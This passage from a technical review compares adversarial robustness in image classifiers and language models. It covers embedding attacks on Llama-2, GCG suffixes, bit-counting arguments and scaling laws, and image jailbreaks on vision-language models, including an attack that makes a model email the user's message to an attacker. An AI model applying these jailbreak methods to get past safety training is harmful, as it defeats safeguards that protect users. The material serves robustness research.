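An attacker who has the model's weights can skip the tokens and feed the network any embeddings at all. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama-2-7b-chat. They converted the prompt into its embeddings E, then adjusted all of them at once by repeating the step

$$\delta^{t+1} = \delta^{t} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_{\delta} L(E+\delta^{t}, y))$$

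where δ is the change to the embeddings, α is the step size and y is the opening of an obliging reply. This is PGD without the projection, so there is no limit on the changes. The minus sign is there because the attacker is lowering the loss on a wanted output, not raising it on a correct label.

The attack produced the compliant opening for every request in the test, after an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes. GCG had used far more computation against the same model, with up to 256,000 evaluations per request, and succeeded on 56% of individual requests. The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, because Schwinn and colleagues counted the triggered reply, and the model sometimes went on to repeat one phrase instead of giving useful instructions.

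The embeddings that the attack finds do not correspond to any words, so an attacker can use them only by running the model on their own computer, not through a chatbot that accepts text. The attack shows that refusal training leaves regions of the embedding space in which the model complies. This alone is unsurprising, since image classifiers also fail completely against an attack without a limit.

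Attacks with a limit are more informative, because they look for vulnerable points near ordinary prompts. Ciosek and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on the embeddings of harmful requests, within a fixed distance of the originals, and also ran GCG on the same three models:

| Model | GCG on tokens | Ten PGD steps on embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4% | 72.1% |
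| Qwen3-4B | 5.0% | 35.6% |

Embedding attacks succeeded more often than GCG on all three models, by 23 to 32 percentage points, though the settings differ in several ways. For instance, the embedding figures leave out requests that the model would have answered anyway. On Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three, GCG almost never succeeded, while a short continuous attack worked on a third of requests. It is still unknown how many of these vulnerable regions of embedding space contain, or behave in the same way as, some sequence of real tokens.

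### Thermometer encoding

Image researchers have already tried making inputs discrete as a defence. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaces each pixel value with a discrete code. This was meant to address a theory that adversarial examples exist because neural networks behave too much like linear functions, so that tiny changes to many pixels add up to a large change in the output. The discrete code was meant to break this linearity.

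The code resembles the column in a thermometer. With ten levels and pixel values between 0 and 1, the k-th digit is 1 if the value is greater than k/10, and 0 otherwise. A value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Adding 0.03, about the usual limit of 8/255, gives 0.69, which has the same code, so the network's input does not change. Adding 0.03 to 0.68 would cross 0.7 and change one digit. The slope is exactly zero between thresholds and the code jumps at each threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

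Buckman and colleagues knew that plain PGD would be an unfair test, so they designed an attack that searches over the discrete codes and trained the network against seven steps of it. They reported that this combination raised the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%, which would still beat today's record of 74%.

Adversarial examples made for an ordinary adversarially trained network, without any knowledge of the codes, cut the defended network's accuracy to 67%, lower than the purpose-built attack did. An attacker who knows everything about a defence should do at least as well as one who knows nothing about it, so the purpose-built attack must have been missing adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner took this as a sign of gradient masking.

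They then attacked the network with BPDA, an approximation technique that also broke other defences that mask gradients. The attacker runs the image forwards through the real codes, but computes the gradient as if each digit rose gradually instead of jumping. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but it points in a useful direction, and the errors matter little over many steps. Using the gradual approximation in the forward pass as well made the attack many times less effective.

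With thermometer encoding alone, accuracy fell to 0%, from 50% under its inventors' attack. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the codes. The codes had therefore made the classifier less robust, because it had trained on attacks too weak to expose its real weaknesses. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) reached a similar view through a more general analysis. It describes the codes as a fancier form of rounding and argues that rounding pixels is unlikely to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers.

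### Masked gradients or fewer valid inputs

Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that discrete tokens limit the effective dimensions of the input and also seem to make the search computationally difficult. Either effect could be protecting language models. Fewer possible inputs would be a real restriction on the attacker, but a difficult search would be gradient masking, and better algorithms should gradually remove that protection.

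There is good evidence of masking. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when attacks without gradients do as well as attacks with them, and the random-number version of PAL practically ties with GCG. Searches also miss solutions that exist. Panfilov and colleagues had agents look for a 15-token suffix that forces a model to write 10 random tokens, which a suffix could in principle do by asking the model to repeat them. The best published method still had a loss of 1.41 after tuning, and the agents' best algorithm reached a loss ten times lower. Only one agent, running GPT-5.5, discovered that it could ask the model to repeat the tokens.

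GCG's original results also suggest that many searches failed even though a working suffix existed. Against Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes optimised for a single request worked for 56% of requests, but one suffix optimised for 25 requests together worked on 84% of 100 new requests from the same benchmark.

Athalye and colleagues also don't consider a defence that takes ten seconds to attack more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. By this standard, requiring 256,000 evaluations from GCG does not make a model more robust if the attack ends in a jailbreak.

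But the comparison with thermometer encoding is imperfect. An attacker facing that defence could submit the same pictures as before, and the codes mostly hid which way to change them. Tokenisation rules out nearly all of the embedding space, because someone typing into a chatbot can't submit the points between tokens. Some token sequences are also out of reach, because a chatbot converts typed text into tokens by its own rules. An attacker who wants "un" followed by "der" may get the single token "under" instead. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GCG discards candidates that change when they are converted to text and back, unless every candidate does.

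BPDA, the approach that defeated thermometer encoding, has also worked poorly on tokens. A ramp approximates the thermometer's steps well because brightness levels are in order, and a slightly brighter pixel means nearly the same thing. PEZ does something close to BPDA for text. It computes the gradient at the nearest real tokens, then uses it to move a point in continuous space. PEZ forced none of the exact strings in 2023, and it still trailed other methods in Ben-Tov and Sharif's 2026 comparison.

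Another of the warning signs doesn't carry over to text generators. Athalye and colleagues regard a success rate below 100% as evidence of a poor attack when there is no limit on how much the attack can change the input, which makes sense for image classifiers. But a language model might have no prompt that leads to a particular forbidden output, and then even a perfect search would fail.

Tokenisation therefore seems to remove most of the inputs an embedding attack could use and to make the remaining attacks harder to find. Successful token attacks still exist for most of the models tested, and better searches keep finding more of them on unchanged models. A low success rate for GCG is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The gap in success rate between embedding attacks and token attacks, such as the 31 points on Qwen3-4B, probably overstates how much discrete input protects a model,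 because part of the gap comes from token attacks that exist but that GCG failed to find.

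## How many bits the attacker controls

Tokenisation leaves an attacker far fewer inputs to choose from, and we can roughly measure the difference in bits. A choice among N options carries log₂ N bits, so choosing one of 1,024 labels takes 10 bits. According to the dimension-mismatch hypothesis, image classifiers are fragile because the attacker controls a huge number of input bits and needs to control only a few output bits. If so, short text prompts should be weak attacks, and long exact outputs should be hard to force.

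### Small changes that add up

The argument began with linear models. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who may change each value by up to ε does best by raising the values with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights. This shifts the score by

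$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^{\top}\delta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where n is the number of pixel values, wᵢ is the weight of the i-th value, and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each value stays the same as the image grows, but the total shift keeps growing. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8 steps, an attack on 12 pixel values shifts the score by about 1, and an attack on the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image shifts it by 246. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and would typically shift the CIFAR-10 score by only 4 or so.

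Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool classifiers, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. A linear classifier that normally confused 3s and 7s 1.6% of the time got 99% of the altered images wrong. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of digits altered with a single gradient step. Training the network on images with random noise of the same size hardly helped, while adversarial training cut its error on altered images to 17.9%.

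In real networks the shift grows more slowly than n, because developers start larger networks with smaller weights. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, their sum grows as √n, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the shift. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that the shift grows as √n in common networks before training.

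However, the strictly linear explanation is wrong. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the line from an image to its adversarial version crosses many of these pieces, more than a line in a random direction does. Small changes can still add up if the attacker keeps recomputing the slopes as they vary along the way.

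Later experiments support the link with input size. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, 2026) shrank the same photographs to a range of resolutions. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions to reach the same success rate. Forcing one particular wrong label took only a little more distortion than forcing any wrong label, and the difference narrowed as resolution rose. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) kept the image size fixed and confined the attacker to a few directions of change, which made adversarial examples hard to find even when the distortion was allowed to be large.

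### An image, a suffix and a long prompt

An ImageNet classifier typically reads 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in total. Within a limit of 8/255, the attacker can change each value by any whole number of steps from −8 to +8, which gives 17 options. A token from the 50,304-token vocabulary of the open Pythia language models carries 15.6 bits.

| Choice | Calculation | Bits |
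|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 ImageNet labels | log₂ 1,000 | 10 |
| A 20-token suffix | 20 × log₂ 50,304 | 312 |
| The embeddings of 20 tokens in Pythia-70M | 20 × 512 numbers × 16 bits | 163,840 |
| A change to an ImageNet image within 8/255 | 150,528 × log₂ 17 | 615,000 |

An attacker controls about 60,000 bits of the image for each bit of the label. An attacker who controls only the suffix has about 1/2,000 as many bits to work with, and would need a prompt of roughly 39,000 tokens to have as many as the image attacker.

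An attacker who controls b bits can submit 2ᵇ different inputs, which can produce at most 2ᵇ different outputs if the model is deterministic. An attacker limited to a 20-token suffix therefore can't force every possible 21-token reply. This limit doesn't prevent an attacker from changing an image's label, and even a 20-token suffix contains far more than the one bit needed to choose between a spam filter's two verdicts. But having enough bits doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because many inputs may produce the same output.

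The surplus in images is large enough for one perturbation to control the labels of many images. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) found that, at full resolution, a single pattern of pixel changes could redirect about 160 different images, each to its own chosen target among 1,000 labels, which amounts to roughly 1,600 bits of output. The changes were larger than 8/255, so the result does not cover the usual bounded attack.

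### Fort's scaling law

Image classifiers have too few labels to show what happens when the output is as large as the input. With language models, both sizes can vary, and *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured the trade-off between them in eight small open models. Each trial used a random context and a random target of t tokens. The attack perturbed the activations of the first a tokens (their vectors just after the embedding step) and adjusted the perturbation for up to 300 gradient steps, with no limit on its size. It succeeded if the model wrote exactly the target when always choosing its most probable next token.

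Fort defined t_max as the target length at which half of the attacks succeed, and found that

$$t_{\max} = \kappa\,\frac{f a}{n}$$

Here f is the fraction of each vector's numbers that the attacker may change, and n is the number of context-and-target pairs that one perturbation must work for at once. The attack multiplier κ, measured separately for each model, is the number of output tokens an attacker can dictate by controlling one input token's activations. For Pythia-1.4B, κ is 128, so an attacker who controls two full vectors should be able to dictate about 256 tokens. If the same perturbation has to work for four pairs, the prediction falls to 64 tokens for each. For this model, the results for twelve combinations of a, f and n all fell close to one straight line.

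To compare models, Fort converted κ into an attack resistance χ, the number of input bits that the attacker spends per bit of output:

$$\chi = \frac{d\,p}{\kappa \log_2 V}$$

In Pythia-70M, a token's vector has 512 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. An attacker who controls this vector can dictate 24.2 output tokens. Each token carries 15.62 bits (the base-2 logarithm of the vocabulary size), so the attacker dictates 378 bits of output. The attacker therefore controls 21.7 bits of the vector for each bit of output dictated, as the paper reports.

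| Model | Vector length d | Attack multiplier κ | Attack resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

If vulnerability depended only on dimensions, χ would be the same for every model. Across all eight models it ranges from 15 to 49, and it differs threefold among the three models with vectors of length 2,048. Fort's description of χ as "remarkably constant", at 16 to 25, applies to the Pythia models. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B, yet an attacker can dictate fewer tokens with each vector. The linear relationship within each model is much better supported than a constant χ across models.

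Images fit a common rate of input bits per output bit even less well. The attacker could set at least 615,000 bits in the pattern that redirected 160 images, and controlled 1,600 bits of output, a ratio of nearly 400 to one. A longer search might have redirected more images and lowered that ratio.

### Tokens against activations

The hypothesis also predicts how much weaker an attack becomes when the attacker can choose only tokens. For Pythia-70M, this restriction cuts the attacker's control from 8,192 bits per position to 15.6, a factor of 525, so the attack multiplier should fall by the same factor, from 24.2 to 0.046.

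Fort measured token attacks with a greedy search that tried every token in the vocabulary at one position, kept the best, and moved to the next. The multiplier was 0.12, so the attacker had to choose about eight input tokens to dictate one output token. Token attacks are therefore far weaker than activation attacks, as predicted, but they use their bits more efficiently, with a χ of 8.3 compared with 21.7. The paper's list of contributions puts the two attacks "within a factor of 2" of each other after accounting for their dimensions. The correct factor is 2.6, which also appears in a table in the paper.

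The agreement depends on how one counts the bits. A model probably doesn't use all 16 bits of each number, as Fort notes, and with about 6 effective bits the two values of χ would coincide. The token search was also crude, since it never went back to improve an earlier choice, and a better search might have widened the gap.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) made a similar measurement in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, but to find out how much text an input vector can store. They placed one adjustable vector before a text and optimised it until the model could reproduce the text. On sequences of random words, the results for two Pythia models come close to Fort's, at 72 tokens for Pythia-410M and 139 for Pythia-1.4B. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors.

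One vector controlled much more text in newer models. Llama-3.2-1B has vectors as long as Pythia-1.4B's, but one vector held 316 tokens of random text, which puts χ at about 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector held 792 tokens, and χ is about 5. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better training lets a model use more of its input's capacity, and *Progressive Cramming* (2026) likewise found that the model processing the vector sets the limit. Attack resistance therefore partly measures how well a model follows its input, and it may fall as models improve.

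The token figure has the same problem. An attacker had to choose eight tokens to control each token of Pythia-70M's output, but asking a modern chatbot to repeat a string, as one *Claudini* agent did, takes only a few more tokens than the string itself. For such a model, χ for tokens can be close to 1.

### Long prompts and easy targets

A 20-token suffix is a convention among researchers and doesn't restrict real attackers. A prompt of 128,000 tokens carries about 2 million bits, more than three times as many as the bounded image attack. If only the number of bits the attacker controls mattered, a chatbot that accepts such prompts would be no more robust than an image classifier.

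Longer attacks tend to work better. *LARGO* (2025), which introduces a gradient-based jailbreak method, reports that success against Llama 2-7B rose from 13% with 50-token suffixes to 65% with 300-token suffixes. But GCG had succeeded on 56% of requests to the chat version of that model with suffixes of about 20 tokens. Although the two tests may have scored success differently, the gap suggests that search quality can matter more than the number of bits available.

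Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, studied prompts of up to 128,000 tokens that put many examples before the request. Length was the main factor in whether an attack succeeded, and even random dummy text could get past a model's safety training. An attacker who fills a prompt at random isn't using those bits to steer the model, so very long prompts must also weaken refusals in some other way.

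The size of the target matters as much as the length of the prompt. Fort's attacks had to produce one exact random string, whereas a jailbreak succeeds with any response in the forbidden set F. A better measure of the attacker's task is the improbability of that whole set:

$$k = -\log_2 \Pr[R \in F \mid P]$$

where R is the model's response to the plain request P. Suppose that a chatbot gives a harmful answer to some request once in a million tries. Then k is about 20 bits. At Pythia-70M's rate of 8.3 input bits per output bit, the attacker needs 166 bits, or 11 tokens. To force one exact string of 100 random tokens at that rate would take more than 800. If the developer made the harmful answer a thousand times rarer, the attacker would need only about five more tokens.

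This calculation is an illustration, since nobody has shown that Fort's rate applies to refusals, and adversarial training may change it. But Kuratov and colleagues found that the limit on what a vector can store depends on how unpredictable the text is to the model, not on its length. One vector in Llama-3.1-8B could hold 1,568 tokens of a novel, but only about half as many tokens of random words. The same principle helps explain how a 20-token suffix can make a chatbot write a whole sentence agreeing to help, even though by Fort's token multiplier it could force only two or three random tokens.

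Defenders may also do better than you would expect from counting bits. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, trained five open models against GCG suffixes of various lengths. Training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30%, even though the longest had six times as many bits. They also proved that protection against suffixes of length M requires training on lengths that grow only as √M, but the proof covers a simplified, linear version of the networks behind language models. The evidence for real chatbots therefore comes from the experiments.

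### The same number of pixels, different robustness

Every CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 input values and ten labels. Under the usual attack, robust accuracy is 0% for a network without a defence and 74% for the best adversarially trained network. Both have the same mismatch between input and output size, so robustness must also depend on something about what the network has learned.

Salvatore and colleagues found that the set of images an undefended network confidently assigns to one label spreads across about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real photographs of one category vary along only about 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to almost every image, so an attacker can reach it with a small change. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets, down to about 250 dimensions for the most robust. This is only a correlation,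 and adversarial training could be causing both changes. They suggest that language models have a similar problem, with huge numbers of meaningless token sequences leading to any given next token, but they didn't measure it.

Another line of work looks inside the network. A layer with a few hundred dimensions often has to represent thousands of features, such as fur, wheels or the French language. Networks manage this through superposition, in which features have overlapping directions. Reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others:

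$$\text{reading of feature } j = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Here aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, and vⱼ · vᵢ measures how much features i and j overlap. Suppose 100 features each overlap with "truck" by 0.1. An ordinary picture might fully activate three of them and add at most 0.3 to the truck reading, which the network can learn to ignore. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.05 adds 0.5, in the same way that many small pixel changes add up in Goodfellow's argument.

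Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built small networks in which they could control how much features overlapped. When a network had as many internal dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy fell when they added classes without adding dimensions. They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the output. With two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, but with ten dimensions the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only cause.

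Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. In their toy networks, more superposition led to more vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. Adversarially trained versions of a real image classifier also showed signs of less superposition, but the researchers had no way to remove superposition and test whether robustness improved. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, likewise cautions that a formula for exploiting overlap doesn't prove that overlap causes the vulnerability.

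There is also direct evidence against the theory. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the number of features per neuron before and after adversarial training. The number fell on hard tasks or in small networks, as the theory predicts, but it rose on easy tasks when the networks had capacity to spare, even though they became more robust.

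Superposition gives no reason to expect text generators' internal representations to be more robust than those of image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues point out, for example, that Llama 3 8B has to distinguish more than 128,000 possible next tokens using vectors of 4,096 numbers. On this account, restricting input to tokens protects a model only by making it harder for an attacker to activate the right combination of features, and an attacker who can submit an image avoids that restriction.

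## Language models that accept images

Vision-language models let researchers keep the text generator and change only the input. If generating text protects a chatbot from adversarial attacks, these models should also resist attacks that alter an image's pixels.

### From pixels to embeddings

LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, two open models from 2023, each join an existing language model to an existing vision encoder, a network that condenses a picture into a list of vectors. A small connecting network, the adapter, converts these into vectors of the same length as token embeddings. MiniGPT-4 turns a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 32 such vectors and places them among the embeddings of the user's words. The language model then processes the sequence

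$$[\,A(E(x)),\; W_{t_1}, \ldots, W_{t_m}\,]$$

where x is the picture, E is the encoder, A is the adapter, and the W terms are the embeddings of the m text tokens.

The vectors A(E(x)) don't have to match any token's embedding, so an attacker can mount something close to an embedding attack on a chatbot through an ordinary image upload. The attacker has slightly less freedom than in a direct embedding attack, because some picture has to produce the vectors.

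Carlini and colleagues ran PGD on the input images of three open models, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and LLaMA-Adapter (which feeds visual information into the language model's inner layers), to make them begin their replies with a chosen toxic phrase. They started from random noise, set no meaningful limit on the changes, and ran at most 500 steps. The attack succeeded every time on all three models.

The changes were also small. Carlini and colleagues measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the averages were 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.5 to 2.7 for two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA-Adapter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, these averages correspond to a typical change of 0.6 to 2.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for a 224 × 224 pixel image. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the averages differ by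 a factor of only three to five.

Text attacks did far worse than image attacks. Carlini and colleagues used two search methods, ARCA and GBDA, with 30 tokens each, to try to make Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, write similar toxic phrases. The success rates were between 0% and 8%. However, this compares the best search for images with poor searches for text, which also missed many solutions that brute force had shown to exist. GCG, a later text search, did far better against Vicuna.

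### Pictures and words against the same model

In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) compared image and text attacks on MiniGPT-4 under more closely matched conditions. The image attack used a picture that takes up 32 positions in the model's input, and the text attack used 32 tokens. Both ran for 5,000 steps to make the same 66 derogatory sentences more probable. The text attack needed about 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss than the image attack, even when pixel changes were limited to 16/255.

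Qi and colleagues then checked by hand how often the model obeyed 40 harmful instructions. For instructions to attack people's identity, the rate was 26% with an ordinary picture, 62% with a picture changed by at most 16/255, 79% with a picture changed without limit, and 59% with the adversarial text. For instructions about violence and crime, the adversarial text lowered the rate from 50% to 24%, while the adversarial pictures raised it to at least 80%. On a separate test of toxic writing, the text attack roughly matched the 16/255 picture. Qi and colleagues warn that better text searches might narrow the gap, which was a reasonable concern because their search method was older than GCG.

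Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, attacked a version of LLaVA built on Llama-2-13B-Chat, using either a picture or a 32-token suffix from GCG itself with no picture. The three goals were to make the model write one exact sentence containing a link, to make it copy the user's message into a command that would email the message to the attacker, and to jailbreak it. Each picture or suffix had to work on user prompts that the attacker had not used to optimise it.

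| Goal | Picture within 2/255 | Picture within 4/255 | Picture within 8/255 | 32 GCG tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write one exact sentence | 0% | 94% | 99% | 13.5% |
| Leak the user's message | 0% | 80% | 73% | 0% |
| Answer harmful requests | 8% | 76% | 92% | 82% |

For jailbreaks, the image attack beats the text attack by only ten points at 8/255 and does worse at 4/255. The gap is much wider for the two goals that require exact output, which fits the earlier argument about bits. The 13.5% understates GCG's success, though, because Bailey and colleagues counted only exact matches. In most of GCG's failed attempts, the model did write the attacker's sentence but then added other text.

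Removing the pixel limit lowered the jailbreak rate to 64%. Bailey and colleagues suspect that the attack was producing the compliant opening it was optimised for, but no answer after it. Their model also answered 4% of harmful requests when shown an unaltered picture of the Eiffel Tower, perhaps because training it to use images had undone some of Llama 2's safety training. Weakened safety training would make image attacks look stronger than they'd be on a carefully trained model, but it doesn't explain the gap in the table, because GCG attacked the same model.

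### Pictures as discrete tokens

The adapter design keeps images continuous, but some models convert them into tokens, as they do with text. For example, Meta trained Chameleon, an open family of multimodal fusion models, from the start on text and images in one shared vocabulary. An encoder turns the image into 1,024 vectors, and the model replaces each vector with a token from a fixed list. This replacement has no usable gradient, so the attacker must again search over discrete tokens, although an image provides about 50 times as many tokens as a typical GCG suffix.

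Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, got around the replacement of vectors with tokens by training a small network to approximate it. They used this network, which they call a tokenizer shortcut, to compute gradients for the pixels. The idea comes from the attacks on thermometer encoding. One version of the shortcut outputs embeddings directly, and the other outputs a weight for every token in the vocabulary, a continuous version of the one-hot vectors in GCG.

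They optimised a separate picture for each of 80 harmful requests to Chameleon-7B and counted successes with the shortcut in place of the real tokenizer, and then with the real tokenizer restored:

| Attack | Shortcut in place | Real tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Picture, embedding shortcut | 70.0% | 0% |
| Picture, one-hot shortcut | 71.3% | 47.5% |
| GCG, 20 text tokens | – | 63.8% |

Rando and colleagues conclude that image attacks outperform text attacks, and they estimate that finding a successful image took about a third of the computation GCG needed. But this conclusion rests on the results with the shortcut, where the model's input is in effect continuous. An attacker who can only upload an image to the unmodified model has to get past the real tokenizer, which makes the image discrete, and in that setting GCG did better by 16 points.

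It is less clear that it made the model more robust. The 47.5% depended heavily on a setting that controls how blurred the token weights are. With the setting at 6 the attack had this success rate, but at 8 it fell to 7.8%, which suggests a fragile search and not a shortage of adversarial pictures. Rando and colleagues also seem to have used the shortcut in the forward computation throughout the optimisation, the same choice that had made attacks on thermometer encoding much weaker. A better attack on Chameleon might well recover some of the lost success. (Circuit breakers trained only on text cut the success of the pictures to under 4%, even with the shortcut in place.)

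### Carrying an attack to another model

All of these gradient attacks need the model's weights. An attacker who lacks them can try a transfer attack, which means optimising an adversarial example on an open model and hoping that it also works on the target. Adversarial images often transfer between classifiers, but how often depends on the method. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made adversarial images on the ImageNet classifier ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. A plain iterated gradient attack fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but it fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, on only 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. GRA, a method designed for transfer, raised the rate to 84.6% on VGG-16 and 46.3% on the vision transformer.

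Image jailbreaks transferred much less between models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 open models with various vision encoders, language models and training data. They optimised each image to make answers that were both harmful and useful more probable across many requests. The image always jailbroke the model it was optimised on, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had been safety-trained. It had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

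Optimising one picture against eight models at once didn't make it work on other models either, though it jailbroke all eight in about as many steps as a single model takes. Bailey and colleagues had found the same with two models. Their picture made those two write the attacker's sentence 99.8% and 80.6% of the time, but never worked on a third.

The exceptions involved near-copies of the attacked model. Schaeffer and colleagues started several models from identical weights and gave some of them extra training data. A picture optimised on one model raised the others' harmfulness scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Transfer weakened as a model trained for longer, and it was strong only when they attacked eight close relatives of the target together. Qi and colleagues, whose attack had a looser goal, also saw partial transfer. Their best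 pictures for MiniGPT-4 raised the share of toxic completions from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which uses the same Vicuna language model, but only from 9% to 18% on a LLaVA model built on Llama 2.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may offer so many more degrees of freedom than a short suffix that an optimiser can easily find a solution that depends on quirks of one model. This can't be the full explanation, because an attacker on an image classifier has similar freedom and still gets some transfer. The methods may also explain part of the contrast. Schaeffer and colleagues used ordinary gradient optimisation, so it is fairer to compare their results with the plain classifier attack's 7.5% to 36.5% than with GRA. A classifier attack also succeeds if it causes any wrong label, which is much easier to cause in an unfamiliar model than a useful answer to a harmful request.

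Text jailbreaks often transfer between language models. For example, Rando and colleagues tested their Chameleon attacks on a LLaVA model. The best GCG suffix raised the model's rate of harmful answers from 8.8% to 41.3%, while the attack images raised it to 10%. Neither attack worked well on the larger Chameleon-30B, where the best suffix reached 6.3% and the images 0%.

### Data space and representation space

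Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that whether an attack transfers between models depends on where it enters the network. A data-space attack changes the input that every model receives, such as the pixels given to a classifier or the words given to a chatbot. A representation-space attack changes a model's internal vectors, which two models can arrange differently even when they behave alike.

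Suppose two networks compute the same function using two internal numbers. The first network stores evidence of harm in the first number and evidence of colour in the second, and the second network swaps them. If an attacker adds 1 to the first number in each network, the first network's estimate of harm changes, but in the second network only the estimate of colour changes. The same change to the input affects both networks' outputs equally, because they compute the same function.

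Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Let the first network's output be w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector and w is a list of weights. The second network has the internal vector Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix, so the two outputs are always equal. Adding the same perturbation δ to both internal vectors changes the outputs by

$$\Delta_1 = w \cdot \delta, \qquad \Delta_2 = w \cdot (Q\delta)$$

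Suppose Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the perturbation of a given length that most damages the first network. The effect of δ on the second network is then about √(2/(πH)) times as large on average, and is as likely to help the defender as the attacker. With 4,096 dimensions, the effect on the second network is about 1% of the effect on the first.

Researchers trained ten copies of one CIFAR-10 classifier from different random starting weights. Perturbations of the pixels transferred among the copies with little loss, but perturbations of internal layers mostly didn't. Of the internal perturbations, those at the first layer transferred best. For language models, the researchers optimised 80 embeddings to place before the user's prompt. These embeddings jailbroke the model they were made for but rarely affected unrelated models. They transferred consistently among 13 further-trained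 versions of one Llama 3 model, whose internal vectors still pointed in nearly the same directions.

On this account, an image acts on a vision-language model as a perturbation of its internal vectors, because the adapter converts the image into vectors specific to that model. Text, by contrast, is common to all the models. Gupta and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on pairs of models from the collection Schaeffer and colleagues had used, and tested them on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign of better transfer between models that shared a language model. They also bypassed the adapter and directly optimised the vectors it would have produced. Those attacks did transfer, which suggests that the models diverge at the adapter.

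However, the proof doesn't show that pictures belong in representation space. Two vision-language models that computed exactly the same function would share every adversarial picture, just as two identical classifiers would, so the failure to transfer must mean that real models respond differently to these unusual pictures. The adapter experiment is better evidence of this than the proof. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacks with optimised embeddings varied a lot between runs, that they tested no fusion models, and that their two measures of similarity are rough. One measure reached 0.99 for some pairs of unrelated models.

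Poor transfer may also reflect the optimisation methods of the time. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised a single picture on one open model. The picture raised jailbreak success rates substantially on several other models, and by less on commercial models.

### Many random attempts

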